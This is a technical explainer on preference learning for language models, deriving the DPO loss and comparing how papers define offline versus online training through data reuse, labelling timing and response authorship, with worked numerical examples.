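# Offline and online preference learning: how data reuse and sampling determine the distinction

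## How does a model learn from preferences?

Preference learning is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons. A judge, either a person or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then shifts the model towards responses like the marked one and away from responses like the other. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. Comparisons help where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The approach became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained this way.

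Researchers call some of these methods offline and others online, but they disagree on what the two words mean. The methods use largely the same mathematics, and a few formulas cover most of it.

### Pairs and policies

A model learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, two responses to it, and a label marking which response is better. By convention, $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to email a professor about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a reason, and the other tells the student to claim to be busy and let the professor deal with it. The first response is labelled as better, so it is $y_w$.

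The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt.

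Training also involves two other policies. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen starting model, and training discourages the policy from drifting away from it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the supervised fine-tuned model as the usual choice. The sampling policy is whatever wrote the responses in the pairs. In the simplest case it is the same model as the reference policy, but often it is not. For one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 dialogues with responses from a language model they could not identify, so they made a reference policy by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses.

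### The Bradley-Terry model

Judges disagree with one another. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce and compare responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that those who labelled the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A label is therefore better treated as a noisy sample of judges' opinions than as a fact about the two responses.

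The standard description of that noise is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each response a numerical score, the reward $r(x, y)$, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

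Here $\succ$ means "preferred to" and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%. A gap of 0.847 gives $1/(1+e^{-0.847})$, or 70%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 70% corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$.

Preference probabilities depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score leaves every preference probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of the reward, but DPO depends on this invariance. The model is also a fairly strong assumption. Because it gives each response a single score, it can't represent a population of judges who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

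### The objective and its solution

Suppose that the true rewards were available. The aim would then be a policy whose responses earn high reward without straying far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ is from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: reward estimates are reliable only on text similar to the text used to fit them,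 and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into the minimisation of the average of $\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \frac{r}{\beta}$. That expression equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, minus a term that the choice of $\pi$ cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide, so the particular distribution is the answer:

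$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

To get the best policy, we multiply the reference policy's probability for each response by an exponential factor that grows with the response's reward, then divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller $\beta$ makes this policy favor higher-reward responses more strongly. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with a reward gap of 0.847. The best policy gives the better response 70% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 84% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 99.98% with $\beta = 0.1$.

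The formula is exact, but computing it directly is impractical because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

### From the solution to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids computing $Z(x)$ by rearranging the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. For any policy $\pi$, let $h_\pi(y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ be its log-ratio on a response $y$, which is the quantity that the KL divergence averages. The derivation takes four steps.

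1. Take the logarithm of the solution and rearrange it, so that the reward appears in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$.
2. Subtract the loser's reward from the winner's. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same in both and cancels.
3. Put the resulting gap into the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of the label now involves only $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
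4. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for its parameters), and minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the stored pairs.

The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The quantity inside the logistic function is the margin, $u$, which is the reward gap that the policy implies. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, every margin starts at zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693. A margin of 0.847 means that the policy, treated as a reward model, assigns 70% probability to the judge's choice. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, reaching that margin means changing the odds between the two responses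 by a factor of nearly 4,800. Spread over a winning response of 200 tokens, this change is only about 4% more probability per token.

Each training step pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the margin. This strength is $0.5\beta$ at a margin of 0, $0.3\beta$ at 0.847, and about $0.05\beta$ at 3. It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. A later variant, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with one that has a finite target for the margin.

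The margin can rise even as the better response becomes less likely. Lambert notes that, in practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both responses but lowers the rejected one's by more. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability lost by the pair must go to responses that no judge compared.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the conditions under which this problem and the original objective have the same best policy, mainly that the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. The closed-form solution also allows any conceivable policy, but a real network can represent only some policies, and training may not find the best of those. The sampling policy isn't part of the loss on a single pair and matters only because it affects which pairs are available to average over.

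### The two-stage route

The older method, which developers generally call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from the same preference pairs but keeps the reward model as a separate network.

The first stage fits the reward model. Developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the pairs. This loss has the same form as DPO's, with an explicit reward gap in place of the margin. The second stage trains the policy in a loop. The policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the software subtracts a KL penalty for departing from the reference policy. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update gains from changing the policy, then raises the probability of responses that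 scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The updated policy generates the next responses.

The second stage needs prompts but no new labels, because the reward model scores the responses in place of human judges. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 unlabeled prompts for the PPO stage. OpenAI also collected some comparisons on responses from the latest policy to fit a new reward model, though most of the responses compared came from supervised models.

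DPO attracted attention because it removes the loop. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Later comparisons have tended to favour reinforcement learning. Lambert, in an edition of the book dated November 2026, cites several that put it slightly ahead, but adds that leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because they are much simpler to run.

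### Updates, batches and passes

Both routes adjust the model's parameters by gradient steps. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, and a gradient step, or update, moves them a small distance in the opposite direction. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every step would be slow, so each update uses the next small group of examples, called a batch. One run through the whole dataset is called a pass, or epoch.

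With 10,000 preference pairs in batches of 100, one pass takes 100 updates, and each pair contributes to one of them. A second pass over the same pairs brings the total to 200 updates. The number of updates to which each labelled pair contributes, called the reuse count, is then two.

A reward model can train on the same response several times in a single pass through the data. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs, with each response appearing in several of them. When the developers shuffled all the pairs, the reward model overfitted within one pass, matching the stored comparisons at the expense of accuracy on new ones. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, so that each response contributed to only one update per pass. According to Lambert, the most common practice is still to train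 reward models for only one pass to avoid overfitting.

### Population loss and empirical loss

The average in the DPO loss can mean two things. The population loss is the average over endless repetitions of the process that produced the data, in which a fresh prompt is drawn, the sampling policy writes two fresh responses, and a randomly chosen judge compares them. Nobody can compute this average. The software instead minimises the empirical loss, which is the average over the $N$ stored pairs, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log\sigma(u_i)$. Azar and colleagues write out the DPO loss in both forms, using the true preference probability of each comparison in the population form and the judge's label in the empirical form.

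Judges might split 70 to 30 on a pair of responses when the dataset holds one label for that pair, from a judge in the majority.

| Margin | Average loss over all judges | Loss on the one stored label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.847 | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 0.049 |

Averaged over all judges, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.847, where the policy's implied preference matches the real 70%, and rises beyond that. On the single stored label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. In a large dataset, other judges' labels on similar pairs counteract this, which brings the average loss over the stored labels closer to the average over all judges for any policy fixed before the data was drawn. This reasoning doesn't cover a policy that has already trained on those pairs, because the policy then depends on the data.

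## What makes a method offline or online?

The terms "offline" and "online" describe how a method's preference pairs were produced and used, but researchers don't all mean the same thing by them. They may be referring to who wrote the responses, when the judge compared them, or how often the policy has already trained on the pair. For a given policy, none of these affects the value or gradient of the DPO loss on that pair.

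"Offline" and "online" can refer to who wrote the responses, when they were labelled, or how often each labelled pair is reused. By the first criterion, responses are on-policy if the current policy wrote them, and off-policy if an older version, another model or a person did. By the second, the distinction is whether a judge supplies the labels before training begins or while it runs. The third is the number of updates to which each labelled pair contributes. The three criteria agree in the extreme cases. A method is offline by all three if a developer downloads a dataset that another model wrote and other people labelled, and makes several passes over it. It is online by all three if the current policy writes two responses, a judge compares them at once, and the software discards the pair after one update. Most real training runs fall between these extremes, and whether they count as offline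 or online depends on the criterion.

### Competing definitions

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit definition. In its method, OAIF, the current policy starts each update by generating two responses to a prompt. A separate language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on the result with DPO or a similar loss. An appendix defines learning as online if the current policy generates the responses and a person, reward model or language model labels them as they are generated. Learning is offline if the responses and labels were fixed before training. This definition depends on which model generates the responses and when they are generated and labeled, but it doesn't address data reuse.

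The appendix also defines on-policy learning, based only on which model wrote the responses. Guo and colleagues add that online training could be off-policy, for instance if it mixed fresh data with stored data. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of online, which already requires responses from the current policy. It makes sense only if "online" refers to when the responses are labeled. Their comparison of six methods has separate columns for on-policy generation and online feedback, but the columns agree in every row.

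The ticks in both columns seem too generous for two of those methods, iterative DPO and RSO. Iterative DPO generates and labels new responses before each round of training. Guo and colleagues argue that data from the starting policy becomes off-policy after the first update because the policy has changed, and the same argument applies within every round of iterative DPO. RSO uses a reward model to filter responses so that they resemble the output of the optimal policy rather than the current one.

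Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, distinguish offline from online methods by the source of the data. In their offline setting, a fixed policy typically generates the responses, while in their online setting the current policy can generate new ones. They class their own IPO-MD as online, though it samples from a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. IPO-MD is off-policy by Guo and colleagues' test, which requires both responses to come from the current policy. This makes it both online and off-policy, a combination that Guo and colleagues had described as seldom used.

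*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal et al., 2024) uses a looser standard. It covers both settings with one formula, in which a sampling policy $\pi^{(i)}$ supplies the pairs for round $i$. The setting is offline if $\pi^{(i)}$ stays the same in every round, and online if $\pi^{(i)}$ is set to the latest policy at the start of each round. Because the sampling policy is updated only between rounds, by the end of a long round the current policy is training on responses from a noticeably older version of itself.

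These differences also appear in surveys. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) classifies OAIF as online DPO and notes that it samples from the current model and collects labels at each iteration. Liu and colleagues sort methods by how they acquire preference data. Methods that use a static dataset are offline, and methods that generate new data are online. A separate category, active learning, covers methods that select which examples to send to annotators. Active learning shows that the timing of labelling can be independent of which model wrote the responses. For example, a developer could keep a pool of old, off-policy responses and buy new labels for the most informative pairs during training.

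Learning theory has an older meaning of "online" that involves neither authorship nor who supplies the labels. Examples arrive one after another, and the learner updates after each one. The usual measure of success is regret. If $z_t$ is the pair that arrives at step $t$ and $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at that moment, the average regret after $T$ steps is

$$R(T) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\theta_t, z_t) \;-\; \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\theta, z_t)\right]$$

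The first sum adds up the loss on each pair as it arrives. The second is the total loss for the best single parameter setting, chosen in hindsight. A learner with low regret has done almost as well as if it had known the whole sequence in advance. The formula does not depend on who wrote the responses.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Online DPO*, apply this sense to preference learning. Their method trains two small add-on modules at different speeds, each with the DPO loss plus a term that compares the two, and they analyse it through regret. The "online" data in their experiments came from existing datasets, including film reviews, Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, so the training is offline by Guo and colleagues' definition. Qi and colleagues nevertheless cite Guo and colleagues when they observe that DPO adapts poorly to online streams of preference data. Liu and colleagues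 list both methods as online DPO, although Guo and colleagues' method generates new responses while Qi and colleagues' processes existing ones in sequence.

Even the learning-theory sense of "online" is sometimes applied loosely. In analysing their own method, Qi and colleagues redefine regret as the gap between the final parameters' empirical loss on all $T$ pairs, including pairs on which the policy has already trained, and the lowest possible empirical loss. This gap is reasonable to study, but it no longer measures how well the learner performed on each pair when it arrived.

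### The same loss in both settings

The name of the loss doesn't settle the matter either. Calandriello and colleagues show this with IPO, whose loss on one pair is

$$\Big(h_{\pi}(y_w) - h_{\pi}(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

where $h_\pi$ is the policy's log-ratio to the reference policy, as in DPO. They start from the average over stored pairs, replace it with the average over everything the fixed sampling policy might write, and then substitute the current policy for the sampling policy. The expression inside the average never changes. In principle the substitution adds a complication, because the parameters now affect which responses the policy writes as well as the loss on them. Calandriello and colleagues ignore the effect on sampling when they compute the gradient, as do Guo and colleagues for DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC. Once the responses exist, the software treats them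 as fixed data.

Given the same pair and parameters, then, an online method and an offline method make the same update. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They ran online IPO and saved every batch of 32 labelled pairs in order, then started again from the same initial model and trained offline on the saved batches. The second run reproduced the first, apart from small numerical differences due to hardware. It was offline in that all its responses and labels existed before training began, but it was effectively on-policy throughout, because the policy at each update matched the one that had generated the batch.

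When Tang and colleagues shuffled the saved batches, this match between policy and data disappeared. The responses and labels were the same, but the policy now trained on them in a different order. On most of the four tasks, performance fell to roughly the level of ordinary offline training. The exception was a dataset from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. On that dataset, training on the shuffled data came much closer to the online result. Authorship therefore depends on how the responses relate to the policy at the time of the update, and saved responses can meet that condition as well as newly generated ones.

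Offline and online IPO use the same loss on each pair, but their best policies can differ. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. The reference policy gives all three equal probability, and $\beta = 0.1$. With unlimited data from a fixed sampling policy, IPO's best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{w/\beta}$, where $w$ is the response's average win rate against the sampling policy's responses. The online version measures $w$ against the current policy instead, so its solution must satisfy the same formula with $w$ measured against the solution itself.

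| Source of the responses | Final share of A | Final share of B | Final share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy writing 45% A, 45% B, 10% C | 62% | 34% | 4% |
| Fixed policy writing 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 10% | 88% | 2% |
| Current policy | 63% | 30% | 7% |

A beats both B and C, but B beats C by a wider margin than A does. A dataset full of C therefore makes B look best, and more data from the same source would not correct this. In the online version, C becomes rare as training proceeds, so B's large win over it counts for less. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the online solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two copies of the policy, so neither copy could do better by changing alone.

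The example depends on preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, if A is equally likely to be preferred over B and over C, then B and C are equally good. Calandriello and colleagues show that when preferences do follow the model, the solution of the original reward-and-penalty objective is a stationary point of both online and offline DPO. In that case, the choice between the two would matter much less if data were unlimited and the sampling policy could produce every response, but real datasets meet neither condition.

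The loss still matters to some extent. Tang and colleagues chose IPO over PPO for their comparison partly because PPO is designed for on-policy samples, and it was unclear how to optimise its loss offline. For DPO, IPO and SLiC, though, "offline" describes how their inventors first used them.

In Guo and colleagues' human evaluation on Reddit summaries, raters preferred online DPO 64% of the time and offline DPO 8% of the time, and the rest were ties. But the online policy trained on its own responses with labels from a large language model, while the offline policy trained on existing responses with human labels. Since the source of the responses, their timing and the judge all differed, we can't tell from this result which of them produced the gain. Tang and colleagues kept the source of the judgements more consistent by labelling online responses with a model trained on the same dataset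 as the offline policy.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the division between online and offline is often inaccurate in practice, because an offline algorithm with a "repeatedly updated data stream" is effectively an online one. But if the new pairs keep coming from an unrelated model, the data is always fresh but still off-policy. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe an evolving dataset as making training more on-policy, which suggests they meant updates from recent versions of the policy.

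### One pass over a fixed dataset

Guo et al., Calandriello et al., and Liu et al. would all describe a single pass over 10,000 stored pairs, in batches of 100, as offline, though a learning theorist could reasonably call it online.

Write $B_t$ for the batch at update $t$, $g(\theta_t, B_t)$ for the average gradient of the loss over that batch, and $\eta$ for the step size. Each update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g(\theta_t, B_t)$$

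Suppose one run trains on stored pairs drawn independently from the process that defines the population loss. In a second run, the same fixed sampling policy generates new responses for every update, and a judge labels them immediately. In both runs, the parameters $\theta_t$ depend only on the starting point and on batches $B_1$ to $B_{t-1}$. Batch $B_t$ is independent of $\theta_t$ and has the same distribution in both runs. By induction, the whole sequence of parameters also has the same distribution, so no test of the trained policy could reveal whether its data was stored or generated during training.

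It follows that, in either run,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(\theta_t, B_t) \mid \theta_t\big] = \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $L$ is the population loss. On average, every update in a single pass follows its gradient exactly. In this optimisation sense the run is online.

The method is offline in the sampling sense, because $L$ averages over responses generated by the fixed sampling policy. As training moves the policy away from the sampling policy, the data become less informative about the responses the policy now favours. The live stream in the comparison has the same weakness because the fixed sampling policy still generates its responses, even though they are new and their labels arrive during training.

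The equivalence ends with the second pass. By update 101 the parameters depend on all 10,000 pairs, so the next batch is no longer independent of the parameters. For example, judges might split 70 to 30 on a pair of responses whose stored label matches the majority. If a live stream produced the same two responses again, a new judge would disagree with that label 30% of the time, whereas the second pass always repeats it. The average gradient over randomly chosen stored batches is now that of the empirical loss, so a guarantee for one pass does not automatically cover the next.

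The assumption of independent draws can fail even during the first pass. Shuffling InstructGPT's overlapping pairs separately in effect reused the responses they shared. Treating each prompt's whole ranking as one draw restores the assumption. Deliberately ordering the data can also break it. Liu and colleagues describe Curri-DPO, which presents pairs with large quality gaps first and closer pairs later, so an early batch is not a random sample of the data.

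Supervised fine-tuning can also mean that the first pass over a preference dataset reuses data. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model on all the responses in the preference datasets, but not on the labels, before running IPO. In some experiments, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the reference policy on only the preferred responses, so the labels had also influenced the starting policy. A strict argument that a single pass uses fresh data needs separate data for the two stages, or at least an account of how much the model learned from the preference data in the first stage.

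### Reuse count and refresh interval

Two numbers describe a run more precisely than either word: the reuse count and the refresh interval, which is the number of updates between one generation of new responses and the next. If every refresh brings $M$ new pairs, the batch size is $B$, the refresh interval is $K$ updates, and the software uses all the pairs equally before replacing them, then

$$\text{reuse count} = \frac{K \times B}{M}$$

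With batches of 100 pairs and a refresh every 100 updates, generating 10,000 new pairs per refresh gives a reuse count of 1. Generating only 2,500 would raise the reuse count to 4 without changing the refresh interval. A developer who can pay for enough labels can therefore set the reuse count and the refresh interval separately.

The five runs below all use batches of 100. The last column gives the largest number of updates between generating a response and using it. For the first two runs, this assumes that the starting policy generated the responses in the dataset.

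| Run | Updates | Labelled pairs | Reuse count | Refresh interval | Greatest age of a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 10,000 pairs | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | Never | 99 |
| Three passes over 10,000 pairs | 300 | 10,000 | 3 | Never | 299 |
| Three rounds of 10,000 fresh pairs | 300 | 30,000 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| Fresh pairs at every update | 300 | 30,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each fresh batch used for four updates | 300 | 7,500 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

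Only two of these runs get the same label under every definition above. The run that makes three passes over fixed data is offline, and the run that uses fresh pairs at every update is online.

The three-round run is online by Xie and colleagues' definition, and Guo and colleagues' comparison lists iterative DPO as using on-policy generation. But only the first of every 100 updates is on-policy by their strict definition. Using each fresh batch for four updates reduces the maximum age of the responses from 99 updates to 3, but it reuses each label more often than three passes over the fixed dataset do. This makes it preferable to the three-round run for limiting staleness, though perhaps not for avoiding overfitting to individual labels. Experiments are needed to determine how much staleness harms a policy in practice.

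If the starting policy generated the dataset, a single pass over it makes the same updates as the first round of the three-round run. A developer who stops after update 100 has done offline DPO, but if they generate another 10,000 pairs and continue training, they have done iterative DPO, which many papers call online. Any guarantee that applies to the first 100 updates holds in both cases.

The reuse count applies to pairs, not to prompts. Tang and colleagues drew prompts from a fixed dataset for both their online and offline runs. The three-round run could also use the same 10,000 prompts in each round and still have a reuse count of 1, because the policy would write new responses each time. The new pairs would provide fresh evidence about how to answer those prompts, but none about prompts outside the list. The population loss defined earlier assumes a fresh prompt for every pair, so a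 run that repeats prompts can fail to match it even if every update uses fresh responses.

New response pairs also need new labels. Guo and colleagues found that it took about 2,000 updates to visibly change a model's behaviour. At 128 new pairs per update, that came to about 256,000 comparisons, which they considered far too many for one person wanting a personalised model. They used a language model as the judge because human labels on that scale would have been too expensive. Many developers use a reward model instead, which raises the question of whether training is online if the responses are new but the reward model was trained on older human preference data.

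### Yi-Lightning's two stages

Commercial developers also use "offline" and "online" loosely. According to *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), 01.AI trained its Yi-Lightning model with DPO in two stages, which it called offline and online.

For the offline stage, 01.AI's own supervised fine-tuned model generated several responses to each prompt, with varying degrees of randomness. A reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses became the preference pair if their scores differed enough. For the online stage, the most recent version of the model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the same reward model scored them to form a pair for the next iteration of training. The company ran two of these iterations.

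The two stages are more alike than their names suggest. In both, a version of the model being trained generated the responses, and the reward model labelled them before the policy trained on them. The offline data was probably close to on-policy at the start, since DPO normally begins from the supervised fine-tuned model. The policy then moved away from its data during the offline stage, and again within each online iteration. The difference is that 01.AI refreshed the responses once per iteration in the online stage. Neither name indicates how often the data is reused, because a developer can make one or several passes over the pairs in either kind of stage.

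The terms "offline" and "online" don't indicate whether pairs are chosen by score, which changes their distribution. The best and worst of 16 responses are not typical samples from the policy, even if the policy has just generated all 16. If the reward model's scores have no ties, the winner comes on average from the top sixteenth of the policy's output and the loser from the bottom sixteenth. The pairs are on-policy in the sense that the policy wrote both responses, but they don't follow the distribution that Calandriello and colleagues assume when they derive the solution of online IPO.

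Described by authorship, timing and refresh, Yi-Lightning's training was iterative DPO in three rounds, and 01.AI called the first round offline.

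## Why does a guarantee for one pass not cover the second?

A one-pass guarantee bounds the gap between the policy's population loss and the best possible loss after training has used each preference pair exactly once. The proof requires each pair to be independent of the parameters when it is used to update them. This fails in the second pass because the parameters already depend on the pairs from the first. A second pass may still improve the policy, but the one-pass proof doesn't show that it will.

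### Fresh labels and unbiased gradients

The smallest example has one prompt, two responses A and B, and judges who prefer A 70% of the time. Suppose that training can set the margin $u$ between A and B directly, with no network in between. Let $c$ be 1 if a judge picks A and 0 if the judge picks B. For either label, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is $\sigma(u) - c$, so an update with step size $\eta$ is

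$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta\,\big(c_t - \sigma(u_t)\big)$$

If a new judge labels the pair at every update, $c_t$ is 1 with probability 0.7 regardless of the current margin. The average change is therefore $\eta\,(0.7 - \sigma(u_t))$, the same change the population gradient would produce, so the gradient estimate is unbiased.

With fresh labels, the average change in the margin is zero only where $\sigma(u) = 0.7$, at a margin of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$. The margin rises on average below that point and falls on average above it. Individual labels still move the margin when it is at 0.847, where a vote for A raises it by $0.3\eta$ and a vote for B lowers it by $0.7\eta$. Averaging the margin over the run, or shrinking the step size during training, smooths these fluctuations.

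### From regret to population loss

The standard guarantee extends this to many parameters. It assumes that the loss on each pair is convex in the parameters, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It also assumes that the gradient is never longer than some constant $G$ and that the parameters stay inside a region of diameter $D$. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves the result in two parts.

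The first part bounds the regret against a fixed parameter setting $\theta^*$. Each update moves the parameters closer to $\theta^*$ whenever $\theta^*$ does sufficiently better on the current pair:

$$\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta^*\|^2 \le \|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 - 2\eta\,\big[\ell(\theta_t, z_t) - \ell(\theta^*, z_t)\big] + \eta^2 G^2$$

When we sum this over $n$ updates, all the distances cancel except the first and the last, so the total regret is at most $D^2/(2\eta) + \eta G^2 n/2$. Choosing $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{n})$ makes the two terms equal, and the average regret is then at most $DG/\sqrt{n}$. The bound holds for any sequence of pairs, even one an adversary picks to make learning hard.

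The second part, online-to-batch conversion, turns the regret bound into a bound on population loss $L$. Here $\theta^*$ is the setting with the lowest population loss.

1. The parameters $\theta_t$ depend only on earlier pairs, and the new pair $z_t$ is independent of those. The expected loss on $z_t$ therefore equals the expected population loss of $\theta_t$.
2. The setting $\theta^*$ does not depend on the data at all, so its expected loss on each pair is $L(\theta^*)$.
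3. Combining these with the regret bound, the population losses of $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ exceed $L(\theta^*)$ by at most $DG/\sqrt{n}$ on average.
4. By convexity, the averaged parameters $\bar\theta$ have a population loss no higher than the average of those losses.

The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\bar\theta)\big] - L(\theta^*) \le \frac{DG}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound. No method can guarantee a faster rate for all problems of this kind, except by a constant factor. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) compares one pass with a method that computes the gradient over all the stored data for every update. Both reach an error of the same order, but the single pass takes roughly $1/n$ of the computation.

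A single pass can last only as long as the data. In *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026), a single-pass experiment with batches of 256 had to stop after 2,269 updates because no complete batches were left. A developer whose policy is still improving at that point can either collect more pairs or make a second pass over the old ones.

### Where the proof fails

The first step of the conversion fails on a second pass because the parameters already depend on $z_t$, so their loss on $z_t$ tends to be lower than on a new pair. *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) identifies this dependence as the obstacle to analysing repeated passes.

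The regret bound still holds on later passes, because it applies to any sequence of pairs, including one that repeats. But regret is then measured only on the stored pairs, so even very low regret over fifty passes means only that the policy fits those pairs about as well as any fixed setting could.

Drawing stored pairs at random instead of in order doesn't fix the problem, because the gradient is then unbiased only for the empirical loss, which is the average over stored examples. *Online Learning* points out that the same theorem applies to this average, which is not the quantity the developer cares about.

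### Ten stored labels

Suppose the developer stores ten labels comparing A and B, eight of which favour A, and trains on them repeatedly. Such a split is quite ordinary when the true preference for A is 70%. Ten judges would split 8 to 2 about 23% of the time, nearly as often as they would split 7 to 3 (27%).

The average change over the stored labels is $\eta\,(0.8 - \sigma(u))$, which is zero when $u = \ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 = 1.386$. The table shows a run that starts at a margin of zero and updates on one label at a time with a step size of 0.01. The figures average out the effect of the labels' order.

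| Passes over the ten labels | Margin | Population loss | Empirical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.649 | 0.622 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.611 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 1.17 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| 200 | 1.35 | 0.635 | 0.501 |
| No limit | 1.386 | 0.639 | 0.500 |

Reusing the data here reduces the population loss for about 47 passes. After that, the margin exceeds the correct value of 0.847 and the population loss starts to rise. The empirical loss falls throughout, so it can't be used to detect this rise.

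The learned margin can be wrong for two reasons. One is optimisation error, the gap between the current margin and the one that best fits the stored labels, which repeated passes remove. The other is sampling error, because eight of the ten stored labels favour A while the true share is 70%. More passes over the same labels can't correct this second error. Collecting more labels would reduce it, and with 1,000 the stored share favouring A would typically fall within about 1.5 percentage points of the true one.

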